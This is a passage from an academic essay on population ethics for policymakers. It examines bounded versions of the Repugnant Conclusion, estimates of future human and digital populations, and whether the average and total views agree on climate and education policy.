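We can choose *g* separately from the rest of the formula, so it can be a straight line up to the limit, as on the total view. Beyond the limit, it can stay straight, level off or be left unspecified. All these versions rank populations within the limit identically, so a policymaker who finds the total view convincing for real decisions can use any of them and leave the Repugnant Conclusion to future research, even if it troubles her.

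The principle that goes with this approach is Bounded Mere Addition, on which adding people with good lives does not make a population worse, other things being equal, if the population is within the bounded domain both before and after the addition. Arrhenius and colleagues argue that this must be at least as plausible as the original principle, since it is the same claim about fewer cases. That is true, but the usual reason for accepting Mere Addition is that the newcomers have good lives and harm nobody, and this reason applies equally to populations above the limit. Someone who accepts only the bounded principle must either find a different reason for it or admit to having no view about the larger populations, which may be good enough for making policy.

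The possibility theorem states that some welfarist axiologies rank all populations and also

- satisfy bounded versions of Dominance, Addition and Minimal Non-Extreme Priority;
- avoid the bounded versions of the Sadistic and Anti-Egalitarian Conclusions; and
- avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion, with no limit on population size.

The proof gives an example. Let *B* be the largest population in the bounded domain, and let *W* = *g*(*n*)*Q*, where *g*(*n*) equals *n* up to *B* and stays at *B* for every larger population.

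Within the domain, this ranking is the same as the total view, which meets all of Arrhenius's original conditions except avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion. The ranking therefore meets the bounded versions of those conditions. A population of *B* people at level 100 has a value of 100*B*. A population at level 1 has a value of at most *B*, however large it is, because *g* never rises above *B*, so no population at level 1 can beat those *B* excellent lives. The ranking thus avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, according to which every population of excellent lives can be beaten by some population at level 1. The same argument works for any *g* that equals *n* up to the limit, never decreases and has a ceiling.

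This ranking still implies the Sadistic Conclusion outside the domain. Suppose the limit is a trillion and a trillion people live at level 100. Adding another trillion at level 1 gives a value of 50.5 trillion, while adding 100 billion at level minus 1 gives about 90.8 trillion, so the ranking implies that it is better to add the people whose lives are bad. This is consistent with the theorem because both enlarged populations are above the limit.

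If the sudden bend in *g* seems arbitrary, *g* can bend gradually instead. It can even be infinitely smooth, which means that *g* and all its rates of change vary without jumps, and still follow a straight line up to some point before bending towards a ceiling. In an appendix, Arrhenius and colleagues mistakenly conclude that an infinitely smooth *g* would have to be a straight line everywhere, which would bring back the total view and the Repugnant Conclusion. Their conclusion would require *g* to be analytic, a stronger property that lets us work out the whole curve from any short stretch of it. It is hard to think of a moral reason why the value of population size should have this property.

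### Why the average view fails the bounded conditions

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without any limit on population size, but it does not satisfy the theorem's conditions because it implies the Bounded Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose 200 billion people live at level 100. Adding 40 billion people at level 1 lowers the average to 83.5, while adding 20 billion at level minus 1 lowers it only to 90.8, so the view ranks the second addition as better. All these populations are of realistic size, so excluding enormous ones does not avoid the problem. Critical-level views with a positive critical level have the same problem.

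Variable-value views fail if *g* is curved anywhere in the domain. When a population of very well-off people has total well-being *T*, adding people whose lives are only just good or only just bad hardly changes that total, so the new population of *N* people has a value of about *T* × *g*(*N*)/*N*. If *g*(*N*)/*N* differed between two population sizes, it would be better to reach the size where it is higher by adding barely bad lives than to reach the other size by adding barely good ones. Avoiding this requires *g*(*N*)/*N* to be the same at every size, which makes *g* a straight line. So when *f* and *h* leave numbers unchanged and *a* is zero, only the total view passes.

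Arrhenius and colleagues reach a similar result from axioms. They assume bounded versions of Mere Addition, separability (the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not alter the ranking) and some other standard principles. Together these require a straight-line *g* and a critical level of zero within the domain.

As Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge, a policymaker who leans towards the average view cannot adopt this response. Neither can a supporter of a person-affecting view. The response removes one objection to using the total view, or a prioritarian version of it, for real decisions. But it gives no reason to prefer the total view if one doubts Bounded Mere Addition or thinks the Bounded Sadistic Conclusion is worth accepting.

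### Bounded versions of the Repugnant Conclusion

If we may restrict the other principles to a bounded domain, we should consider restricting the Repugnant Conclusion too. Arrhenius and colleagues give two ways to do this. The first, Bounded Repugnant Conclusion I, is that for any population of very good lives in the domain, there is a better population in the domain whose members all have very low positive well-being. This is trivially false, because if the largest population in the domain consists of very good lives, the domain contains no larger population to outweigh it.

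Bounded Repugnant Conclusion II states that for some very large populations of very good lives, the domain contains a better population in which everyone has very low positive well-being. The total view can easily imply this. Suppose that an excellent life is worth 100 barely good ones and the limit is 10⁵⁸ lives. Then 10⁵⁸ barely good lives have as much total well-being as 10⁵⁶ excellent lives, so they are better than any smaller number of excellent lives. Parfit's original claim was about populations of at least ten billion people, and 10⁵⁶ is far above that minimum.

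If the limit on population size is *B* and an excellent life is worth *r* barely good ones, the total view ranks any population of fewer than *B*/*r* excellent lives below some possible population of barely good lives. When *r* is 100, the total view avoids ranking Parfit's ten billion excellent lives below such a population only if the limit is at most a trillion.

The ratio *r* is meaningful only if well-being has a true zero, which is a stronger assumption than the original impossibility theorem needs. The result also depends on where that zero is. If lives at levels 100 and 1 are actually 99.1 and 0.1 above the point where a life is neutral, the ratio is 991 instead of 100, and a limit of 9.9 trillion would be enough to protect the ten billion.

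These results may also point to a new impossibility theorem. In the simplest version of the formula, only the total view avoids the Bounded Sadistic Conclusion, but in a large domain the total view implies Bounded Repugnant Conclusion II, so no theory of this form can avoid both. Arrhenius and colleagues suspect that more general theorems may hold within bounded domains but do not prove any.

### How many lives are possible?

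A limit of a trillion is low if we count people over the whole of history. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the Population Reference Bureau, estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, and a trillion is about 8.5 times that. The bureau had to guess at the size of prehistoric populations and thinks its total may be too low.

Since far more than ten billion people have already been born, Parfit's comparison has to be about groups of future people. PRB expects about 2.07 billion births between 2035 and 2050, or 138 million a year. If births continued at that rate, another trillion people would be born in about 7,200 years. Birth rates could fall a long way, but 7,200 years is short compared with the roughly 200,000 years our species has already existed. A limit of a trillion is easier to defend for a decision that affects only one generation, because a trillion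 people alive at once would be about 125 times the present population.

Over longer periods, the number of possible lives is much larger. If a planet held a billion people for a billion years and each lived for a century, it would have 10¹⁶ inhabitants. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ lives assumes a civilisation that settles the stars within reach and uses their energy to run computers. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, explains that such a civilisation could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ human lives as emulated brains. That is 10²⁷ operations per life. Bostrom regards 10⁵⁸ as a lower bound, though it depends on whether emulated brains would have lives at all.

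The table gives the number of excellent lives below which the total view prefers some population of barely good lives.

| Largest possible population | If an excellent life is worth 10 barely good ones | If it is worth 100 | If it is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 billion (PRB's projection of everyone born by 2050) | 12.1 billion | 1.21 billion | 121 million |
| 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion |
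| 10¹⁶ (one planet for a billion years) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
| 10⁵⁸ (Bostrom's estimate) | 10⁵⁷ | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁵⁵ |

Large numbers of digital minds could exist much sooner than Bostrom's scenario would require. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the numbers are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. If there were ten billion at any time, and new ones replaced them all every year, a trillion would have existed within a century. Shiller does not predict such rapid turnover, but a limit of a trillion may be too low even for decisions about this century.

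Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such systems are possible and a 65 per cent chance that one will exist by 2100. Assuming the first one appears by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. Even so, few of these experts were confident that digital lives are impossible or don't count, as anyone who wants to exclude them from the domain would need to be.

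Digital minds also make it harder to say what counts as one life. Shiller says that a single model on one group of chips might provide a hundred virtual friends, and he counts each friend as an individual because users would see it that way. By another method of counting, there might be only one mind. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, notes that a digital mind might fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours, so its well-being could be far greater than a human's. This would raise both the value of an excellent life relative to a barely good one and the number of possible lives. But with a limit of 10⁵⁸ lives, an excellent life would have to be worth at least 10⁴⁸ barely good ones to ensure that no possible population of barely good lives could outweigh Parfit's ten billion excellent ones.

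### Unlimited numbers or extreme trade-offs?

Whether the possibility theorem helps depends on what people find repugnant about the Repugnant Conclusion. One answer is that for any population of excellent lives, however large, some population of lives barely worth living would be better. If so, limiting population size solves the problem, because some populations of excellent lives then have no better alternative. Budolfson and Spears point out that unlimited numbers also cause problems when each comparison holds population size fixed. Without a limit on the number of people, enough trivial benefits can outweigh something that seems far more important. Perhaps we should distrust our intuitions about such cases.

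The other answer is that people object to any extreme trade of quality for quantity. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson describe the conclusion as an implication of rankings in which the number of people can make up for changes in the quality of each life. Their description does not mention unlimited numbers. This answer also fits how people react to Parfit's example. They compare A with Z and find it hard to believe that Z is better. A limit on the size of Z would not reassure them if Z could still be large enough to rank above A. On this reading, Bounded Repugnant Conclusion II is about as troubling as the original.

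Budolfson and Spears reply that we cannot reject a theory for allowing significant trade-offs between quantity and quality, because any plausible theory based on well-being has to allow them. But one could accept modest trade-offs and still reject extreme ones. For example, one can reasonably think that twice as many people at level 80 are better than the original number at level 100, but that no number of people at level 1 would be better than that original population.

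However, modest trade-offs add up. Suppose a population of ten billion people at level 100 repeatedly doubles, and each doubling reduces everyone's well-being by a fifth. After 21 steps there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ people, all below level 1. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final population is better than the first. With a limit of a trillion people, the sequence has to stop after six steps, with 640 billion people at level 26. A low limit therefore blocks the argument while people still have reasonably good lives. But a limit of 10⁵⁸ allows all 21 steps, so anyone who accepts transitivity and denies that the final population is better has to reject at least one of the modest trade-offs.

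Cowen tried to avoid extreme trade-offs by revising the value of a drab life. He thought that we cannot judge what one such life is worth without imagining billions of them. He argued that each child would still be precious if there were many more children, but that picturing a world full of mediocre hot dogs makes us value each one less, and he suggested that drab lives are more like the hot dogs. If there is a maximum possible population, however large, each drab life can have a positive value so small that even the maximum number of them cannot outweigh fifty billion excellent lives. Adding a drab life would still always make things slightly better, so this solution keeps Mere Addition.

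Cowen admitted that he had no conclusive argument for valuing drab lives in this way. With a population limit of 10⁵⁸, a drab life would have to be worth less than 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of an excellent one. If scientists revised the limit from a trillion to 10⁵⁸, we would have to lower our estimate of how good a drab life is, even though the life itself had not changed. It is more natural to judge how good a life is by what happens in it.

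If the objection is to extreme trade-offs, Arrhenius and colleagues face a dilemma about where to set the limit on population size. A very high limit covers every real decision but also allows extreme trade-offs. A limit of a trillion lives excludes most of those trade-offs but may also exclude some real decisions. They ask whether there are good reasons for a lower limit, and one possibility is to set a different limit for each decision. A housing subsidy that changes the number of births by a few million does not need a theory that covers 10⁵⁸ lives. A decision that affects whether humanity survives or creates digital minds might need one.

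Even in a large domain, Bounded Repugnant Conclusion II concerns how the total view ranks populations. It does not imply that a government following the total view should ever create the drab population, because the domain limits only the number of people and so includes populations that nobody could bring about. In the previous section's resource-sharing model, welfare in the best feasible population was usually well above neutral. Something similar may be true of digital minds. If a happy digital mind needs little more computing power than one whose life is barely worth living, then on the total view it is better to use the available computers for happy ones.

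## When rival views recommend the same climate policy

A government can also act without settling population ethics if every view it takes seriously ranks the same option first. Arrhenius and colleagues call this dominance, which is unrelated to the Dominance condition in Arrhenius's impossibility theorem. They suggest climate policy may be such a case, because the rival views could all favour cutting emissions as fast as possible.

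### Limited and coarse options

In one imaginary case, a government chooses how far to decarbonise the economy, from not at all to completely. On both the average view and the total view, every further step makes the outcome better, so both recommend decarbonising completely. The views still disagree about stopping at 90 per cent, which is only slightly worse than going all the way on the average view but much worse on the total view. A government that can decarbonise completely can ignore this disagreement, and it doesn't need a common scale for comparing the two views' values.

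Limits on what governments can do make agreement more likely. Suppose the ideal cut in emissions is 6 per cent a year on the average view and 9 per cent on the total view, and that on each view a policy is better the closer it comes to the ideal. If governments can manage at most 4 per cent, both views recommend 4 per cent.

Budolfson and Spears add that the options may be coarse, since many politicians can choose only a broad policy, such as making rapid decarbonisation a priority. If the average view's ideal is 5 per cent, the total view's is 7, and the only options are 2, 6 and 10, both views recommend 6. But coarse options can also magnify a small disagreement. With ideals of 7.9 and 8.1 per cent, the average view would recommend 6 and the total view 10.

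Budolfson and Spears think real climate policy has a corner solution, in which emissions are cut as fast as possible. Warming lowers average well-being, and it may also reduce the number of people who ever live. They argue that the loss of average well-being alone justifies full decarbonisation within about fifty years. An official who switches from the average view to the total view gains another reason to cut emissions, but she is already cutting them as fast as she can. The argument requires both effects to favour faster cuts. If the people whom warming prevents from living would have had bad lives, the total view would count their absence as a benefit and might recommend slower cuts.

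### Population and the best carbon price

Budolfson and Spears rely on calculations by Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*. These use the 2013 version of DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. In DICE, economic output causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys a share of later output that increases with the square of the temperature rise. A carbon price reduces emissions but has an economic cost now. The model finds the path of carbon prices that maximizes discounted well-being over time. At the optimum, the price equals the social cost of carbon, which is the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide would do.

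Scovronick and colleagues ran the model with two measures of value. The total version is

Σ *L*ₜ · *u*(*c*ₜ)/(1 + ρ)^*t*,

where *L*ₜ is the population in period *t*, *u*(*c*ₜ) is the well-being of someone with that period's average consumption, and ρ is the annual rate at which later well-being loses weight, normally 1.5 per cent. The average version leaves out *L*ₜ. It adds up the average well-being of each period, so a crowded century counts no more than a sparsely populated one.

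They combined these measures with the United Nations' 2015 population projections. According to Princeton SPIA's *Are the Grandkids Worth It?* (2017), the high, medium and low projections put the population in 2100 at 16.6, 11.2 and 7.3 billion. Fertility is half a child per woman higher in the high projection than in the medium one, and half a child lower in the low one.

On the total version, the best carbon price for 2025 is 85 per cent higher with the high projection than with the low one, and the difference grows to 120 per cent by 2050. Full decarbonisation also comes more than half a century earlier with the high projection. On the average version, the difference in the 2025 price is only 5 per cent, though it grows later.

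The best peak temperature is lower when the population is larger, on both versions but especially on the total one. Although more people cause more emissions, a larger population also raises the best carbon price, which brings forward the date when emissions end. An earlier study found the opposite using a 1994 version of DICE, which mistakenly assumed that eliminating a given fraction of emissions would cost a growing share of income over time.

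The 85 and 5 per cent figures measure the effect of population growth under each version, not the gap between the two versions' prices. A larger population produces more emissions, which affects the price on both versions. It also means more people suffer from the warming, which gives later periods extra weight only on the total version. In an appendix, Scovronick and his co-authors separate these two effects by using one population projection to calculate emissions and another to weight well-being. In the next few decades, the best price depends mostly on the projection used for the weights. The emissions projection becomes more important late in this century, when the difference in emissions has built up.

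To isolate the effect of the ethical view, we have to keep the population path fixed. On the high path, the population in 2100 is about 2.1 times that in 2020, so the total version gives 2100 about 2.1 times as much weight relative to 2020 as the average version does. The ratio is 1.4 on the medium path and 0.95 on the low path. So if population growth is slow, the two versions weight this century's generations almost alike.

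The appendix also gives prices in dollars from a version of the model that divides the world into regions, but only for the total version.

| Year | Price per ton, medium population | Price per ton, low population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $30.37 | $23.53 | 29% |
| 2045 | $58.01 | $41.66 | 39% |
| 2065 | $97.63 | $64.45 | 51% |

Sub-Saharan Africa influences these differences most. If it alone followed the low projection, the 2025 price would be 10.9 per cent lower than under the medium projection.

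### How one study can support both conclusions

In 2017, Scovronick and colleagues wrote that "how future population is valued importantly determines mitigation decisions". Two of them, Budolfson and Spears, later cited the same results as evidence that the average and total views agree on climate policy. The claims are compatible because the first is about the best policy in a model without political limits, while the second is about the best policy that governments could carry out.

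Suppose the best carbon price is $20 on the average view and $30 on the total view. If voters would accept at most $10, both views recommend $10. If voters would accept up to $25, the average view recommends $20 and the total view $25. A corner solution for both views therefore requires the political limit to be below the lower of the two prices, not just below the higher one.

Budolfson and Spears think that both views recommend more than is feasible, which would make cutting emissions as fast as possible the best feasible policy on either view (a corner solution). But in the DICE runs they cite, limiting warming to 2 or even 3 degrees takes more effort than is optimal. So if governments can limit warming to 3 degrees, the best policy on each view is feasible, and cutting emissions as fast as possible would go further than either view recommends.

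Budolfson and Spears judged feasibility in 2022, and they acknowledge that whether climate policy has a corner solution is an empirical question whose answer can change with politics and technology. Cheaper clean energy would not necessarily move governments away from the corner, because it increases both the cuts they can achieve and the cuts worth making. Political limits may also hold back policy for the next decade or two but not for the whole century, in which case the rival views could agree on what to do now and disagree later.

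Other assumptions make stricter policy optimal. With ρ at 0.1 per cent and the high population path, full decarbonisation is best by about 2055. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* reports similar support for strict policy. When researchers put experts' opinions about discounting into an updated version of DICE, the results favoured policies in line with the United Nations' climate targets. But this agreement is about how to weigh present against future consumption, and the experts could still disagree about population.

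There is also a simpler reason to doubt that the 2017 results reveal a conflict between population axiologies. DICE takes population size as given, so climate policy in the model cannot change how many people live. If the number of people who will ever live is fixed at *N*, average well-being is the total divided by *N*, a critical-level view subtracts the same amount from every option's total, and a variable-value view multiplies every total by the same number. These three views therefore rank the options exactly as the total view does. Scovronick and colleagues themselves make this point about one form of the average view, which divides discounted total well-being by the discounted number of people and would give the same carbon prices as the total view. They also note that changing the critical level would not affect the best price.

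Their own average version gives different prices because it averages within each period and weights every period's average equally before discounting. This is a reasonable way to represent a government that cares about living standards per head, but philosophers usually define the average view over everyone who ever lives. To find out whether that view conflicts with the total view, we need a model in which climate policy changes how many people will live.

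### When warming could end humanity

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which warming raises the risk of extinction. In the model, humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of going extinct for other reasons, and each degree of warming above the first adds an annual risk *b*. If warming stays at two degrees for a century and *b* is also 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving the century falls from 90 to 82 per cent.

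Méjean and colleagues value a history in which *N* people live before extinction as

*N*^(β−1) Σ *n*ₜ [*u*(*c*ₜ) − *u*(*c̄*)],

where *n*ₜ is the size of generation *t* and *c̄* is a threshold level of consumption. Setting β to 0 gives an average view, and setting it to 1 gives a total view that counts well-being from the threshold. Values in between give more weight to population size than the average view and less than the total view. The value of a policy is its expected value over the possible dates of extinction. Later generations do not lose weight merely for being later, though their well-being counts for less to the extent that they might never exist.

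They then compare three policies: carrying on as usual, limiting warming to 3 degrees, and limiting it to 2 degrees. The table shows which of the three is best when aversion to inequality is fairly low (1.5 on their scale).

| Annual extinction risk added by each degree | Average view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 °C | 2 °C |
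| 1 in 100,000 or more | 2 °C | 2 °C |

Neither view ever recommends carrying on as usual. Both recommend 3 degrees if warming does not threaten survival and 2 degrees if the threat is large enough, but in between the total view recommends the stricter policy. They agree on 2 degrees even at the quite small risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for each extra degree of warming, which adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction over a century. With greater aversion to inequality (2.5), they still disagree at that risk but agree on 2 degrees once it is ten times as high.

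In the model, the average view gives a reason to prevent extinction because later generations are richer, so a longer history has higher average wellbeing. If later generations were worse off than we are, early extinction would raise the average, and the two views could recommend opposite policies.

The results also depend on the time horizon. Méjean and colleagues had to run the model for at least 10,000 years, because stopping earlier leaves out lives that a safer climate makes possible and can wrongly make business as usual seem best. Nobody has good evidence about the size of *b*, or about the background risk of extinction, which they took from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The model therefore shows how large the risk would have to be for the views to agree on climate policy, but it cannot establish that the actual risk is that large.

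*Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023) extends this work and finds that even a very small risk of catastrophe justifies strict policy. The "opposite views" of the title are mainly views about inequality between generations. Economists usually find that greater aversion to inequality favours weaker climate policy, because weaker policy places less of a burden on the present generation, which is poorer than later ones. *When opposites attract*, an earlier draft, explains why very high aversion favours strict policy when there is a risk of catastrophe. Weak policy could lead to a history with few people, all relatively poor, which is especially bad on a view that gives priority to the poor.

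In the 2023 article, the total amount of carbon humanity should emit falls as the value placed on large populations rises, but barely changes at extreme levels of inequality aversion. The average and total views may therefore both recommend 2 degrees of warming over 3, but recommend different emissions limits when any limit can be chosen.

### The education of girls and women

Arrhenius and colleagues also describe a policy that reduces the number of births and still comes out best on every plausible view. A rich country or an aid agency invests in the education, well-being and social status of young women in developing countries. They suppose that this has four consequences:

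1. The women in the programme and the people around them have better lives.
2. Less climate change and faster economic development raise average well-being in the long run.
3. Some people who would have had good lives this century are never born, because women with more education and power choose to have fewer children.
4. The lower threat from climate change raises the expected number of good lives in the future by more than the number lost this century.

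On the average view, the policy is an improvement because people are better off in every period. The average across all periods also rises, because a larger share of all the people who ever live are alive later, when lives are better. On the total view, the lost births count against the policy, but the larger number of future lives outweighs them. The worst-off people may well gain too, which would make the policy an improvement on views that give them priority. On a person-affecting view, the benefits to existing women would count in the policy's favor, and the births that do not happen would not be a loss.

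All four consequences are empirical assumptions, as is the claim that later people will be better off. Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more certainty than social science can provide. The first assumption is the safest, because it describes what such programmes are meant to do. The third is also plausible, since many studies find that women with more education have fewer children. It is less certain how much a programme would lower fertility.

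The climate part of the second assumption is weaker. In *Is Less Really More?*, Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2023) found that any plausible change in population growth would have only a small effect on warming compared with its long-run effect on productivity. Population size responds to a change in growth only after many decades, when emissions per person should be much lower. Spears and Budolfson likewise concluded that fertility policy is unlikely to reduce emissions much. Scovronick and his co-authors point out that education could even raise emissions per person by making people more productive.

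These findings are a serious problem for the fourth assumption, that the programme helps the climate enough to make up for the missing births. Suppose the programme makes every future generation 1 per cent smaller. The expected number of future lives then rises only if humanity's expected future gets more than 1 per cent longer. The requirement is lower if the effect on births is temporary. Suppose the programme prevents 100 million births this century and the population later returns to its old path. If 100 billion people would otherwise still be to come, a future 0.1 per cent longer would be enough. Even this is a lot to expect from a small reduction in warming.

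Arrhenius and colleagues refer to the 2017 paper for a detailed evaluation of the example, but its results do not support the fourth assumption. In DICE, climate change cannot affect how many people live. Moving from the medium to the low population path raises social value by 0.6 per cent on the average version, but reduces it to 40 per cent of its former level on the total version. The 40 per cent figure uses DICE's critical level, an income of $3,775 a year. With a critical level of zero, it would be 78 per cent. In either case, the savings on climate policy are far too small to make up for the value lost by having fewer people.

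The total view could still recommend the programme if the people who do live gain enough. If the population were 2 per cent smaller, average well-being would have to rise by slightly more than 2 per cent to keep the total from falling. Better health and faster development might achieve this, in which case the argument would not need a claim about extinction. The example therefore supports programmes that greatly improve people's lives more strongly than it supports reducing births to protect the climate.

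### When agreement on the best option is not enough

Even if both views favour cutting emissions as fast as possible, officials often need an exact figure. Governments use the social cost of carbon to judge individual regulations, and they can't tell whether a particular one is worth its cost from the goal of cutting emissions "as fast as possible". At the illustrative prices of $30 a ton on the total view and $20 on the average view, a regulation that costs $25 per ton of emissions avoided is worth its cost only on the total view.

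Even if all of climate policy is too weak, not every regulation that reduces emissions deserves support. Money and administrative effort are limited, and a regulation that costs more than the harm it prevents leaves less for better ones. A government with a fixed climate budget might avoid this problem by choosing whatever reduces emissions most cheaply, but it would still have to decide how large the budget should be.

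Arrhenius and colleagues raise a similar objection about political capital. A politician may have to accept 95 per cent decarbonisation instead of 100 to get a health care reform through parliament. The average and total views both rank 100 per cent first, but she needs to know how much worse 95 per cent would be. Suppose that on the average view the weaker climate policy loses 1 unit of value and the health reform gains 3, while on the total view the climate policy loses 10 and the reform gains 4. Accepting the deal is then better on the average view but worse on the total view. Each view weighs the deal on its own scale, so a method for comparing the scales would not remove the conflict.

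The objection is strongest where a catastrophe could greatly reduce the population, as Broome feared. The 2017 results leave out this possibility, because DICE has a fixed population and no tipping points. Méjean and colleagues include extinction, but not a collapse that leaves some people alive. Suppose a policy removes a 1 per cent chance that the population will be half its expected size for the rest of history, with the survivors as well off as people would otherwise have been. On the total view, it is worth sacrificing up to 0.5 per cent of everyone's well-being for this policy, but on the average view it is worth sacrificing almost nothing. Supporters of both views could accept the policy if it were free, but they may disagree about funding it when the money could go to schools and hospitals instead.

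## How past lives change what each view recommends

That last comparison leaves out everyone who has already lived, but a population axiology ranks whole histories. If future people would be better off than past people were, losing half of them is bad even on the average view, because it lowers the average over history even when the survivors live as well as anyone would have. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at level 20 and 50 billion more will live at level 80. The average over history is 40, but it falls to 32 if only 25 billion of the later people live.

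Budolfson and Spears think that textbook examples obscure this, because they compare two separate populations as if nobody else had ever existed. A real policy adds lives to a background population, made up of all the lives, including past ones, that the decision does not affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it by counting the lives at each level of well-being. If one option leads to 5 million lives at level 60 and the only alternative leads to 7 million, 5 million lives at that level belong to the background, even if the two options bring entirely different people into existence.

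### More people who are each worse off

Suppose again that 100 billion people have lived at level 20, and that a government can choose between two futures.

| | 50 billion more people at level 80 | 100 billion more people at level 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the added people | 80 | 70 |
| Average over all of history | 40 | 45 |
| Total well-being added | 4,000 billion | 7,000 billion |

The average view would favour the smaller population if we counted only the added people. When we count everyone who has ever lived as well, it favours the larger one, as the total view does, although everyone in the larger population is worse off. Welfare in both populations is above the existing average of 20, so adding either one raises the average, and adding the larger one raises it more.

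The two views still disagree about how much worse off the larger population may be. With 100 billion people, the second future is better on the average view if they live above level 60, and on the total view if they live above level 40. With more people, the average view allows a lower level, but always above 40, because lives at 40 or less cannot lift the average over history above 40. On the total view, level 1 is enough if there are more than 4 trillion people.

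### Budolfson and Spears's general argument

Budolfson and Spears extend this result to views that are sensitive to inequality. They use a population's equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of well-being at which a population of the same size would be exactly as good if everyone had that level. For the total, average and critical-level views, this is average well-being. For a view that gives extra weight to the worse off, it is below the average whenever well-being is unequal. On the square-root formula discussed earlier, for example, two people at levels 100 and 0 have an equivalent of 25.

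The argument has two main premises:

1. The Empirical Premise. The equally distributed equivalent of the future will be higher than that of the past, and higher than the critical level if the view has one.
2. Convergence in Equivalence. If we start from any population and keep adding lives at level *u*, the equally distributed equivalent of the whole population approaches *u*.

The argument also makes three technical assumptions: copying an equal and sufficiently well-off population does not make things worse, an equal population is better if everyone in it is better off, and small changes in well-being do not make its value jump. It follows that for any expected future, there is a better one with more people who are each worse off. As the number of future people grows, the past has less influence on the equivalent for the whole of history, which rises towards the level of the future. Each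 future person can therefore be slightly worse off, and the outcome can still be better overall.

The conclusion is only that some larger and poorer future is better than business as usual, and a different future might be better still. The loss per person may also have to be tiny. Suppose business as usual would produce 10 trillion future people at level 80. With 100 billion past people at level 20, the average over history is 79.4. On the average view, no number of extra people could make up for a fall in future well-being from 80 to 79, because the average over history would stay below 79. On the total view, 14.3 per cent more future people would make up for a fall to 70. If the background population includes only past humans, the argument brings the two views' recommendations close together for a short human future but not for a very long one.

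Budolfson and Spears support the Empirical Premise with the large falls in mortality and poverty and the spread of literacy. This is good evidence that people today live better than their ancestors, but the premise is about everyone who has yet to live. If future lives are worse than past ones, the average and total views conflict again. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived at level 20, and the choice is between adding 50 billion at level 10 and adding 100 billion at level 9. The average over history is 16.7 with the smaller addition and 14.5 with the larger one, so the average view favours fewer people while the total view favours more. The premise is also harder to satisfy on views that give great weight to the worst off, because a miserable minority could pull the future's level, as those views measure it, below the past's.

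The total, average, critical-level and variable-value views all satisfy Convergence in Equivalence, and so do their prioritarian and egalitarian versions. Some views that weight people by their rank do not. Maximin ranks populations by their worst-off member, so one miserable person fixes the equivalent however many happy people are added. The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber developed a less extreme view, in which the worst-off person gets the most weight and each better-off person in turn gets β times the weight of the person before, where β is a constant below 1. If β is 0.9, the worst-off person always has at least a tenth of the total weight, so if she is at level 0 and everyone else is at 100, the equivalent never rises above 90.

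Some other views reject the premise because they hold that enough of one kind of well-being outweighs any amount of a lesser kind. Budolfson and Spears object that anyone who rejects Convergence in Equivalence must let an arbitrarily small fraction of the population matter more than almost everyone else. Tarsney and Thomas find the rank-discounted view especially strange when the background is large. Suppose many people already live at level 100, and we can add either two people at 99 or one at 98 and one at 1,000. With β at 0.9, a background of 86 people is enough to make the first pair better, because the person at 1,000 ranks last and gets almost no weight.

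The argument does not apply to person-affecting views, because on many of them the happiness of extra people cannot offset a loss to others.

### When the average view works like a critical-level view

Tarsney and Thomas ask what happens as the background population grows. Suppose it has *N* people with average well-being *c*, and a policy adds *n* people whose average is *q*. The average over everyone then changes by

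*n*(*q* − *c*)/(*N* + *n*).

The numerator is the value of the added people on a critical-level view whose critical level is *c*. If *N* is much larger than the number of people any option adds, the denominator is close to *N* for every option, so the numerators determine the ranking. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if this critical-level view ranks one option above another, the average view does too when the background population is large enough.

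Their theorem also states how large is large enough. Let the better option on the critical-level view add *n*₁ people with a critical-level value of *V*₁, and let the other add *n*₂ people with a value of *V*₂. The average view agrees if

*N* > (*n*₁*V*₂ − *n*₂*V*₁)/(*V*₁ − *V*₂).

In the example above, the critical level is 20. The 100 billion people at level 70 have a value of 5,000 billion and the 50 billion at level 80 have a value of 3,000 billion, so any background of more than 25 billion people is large enough. A much larger background may be needed when *V*₁ and *V*₂ are nearly equal.

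The average view can agree with a critical-level view and still disagree with the total view. Suppose the government can instead add 150 billion people at level 30. Their total well-being is 4,500 billion, so the total view ranks them above the 50 billion people at level 80. A critical-level view with a critical level of 20 ranks them lower, because their value is 1,500 billion, compared with 3,000 billion for the smaller group. The average view also ranks them lower, because the average over history would be 26 instead of 40. The average view would still disagree with the total view however large the background became, as long as the background's average stayed at 20.

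The average view approaches the total view only if the background average is close to zero. If that average is negative, the average view can count creating people with bad lives as an improvement. For example, with a large background population at level minus 5, adding people at level minus 2 raises the average. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas therefore warn that their results are not necessarily good news for supporters of the total view.

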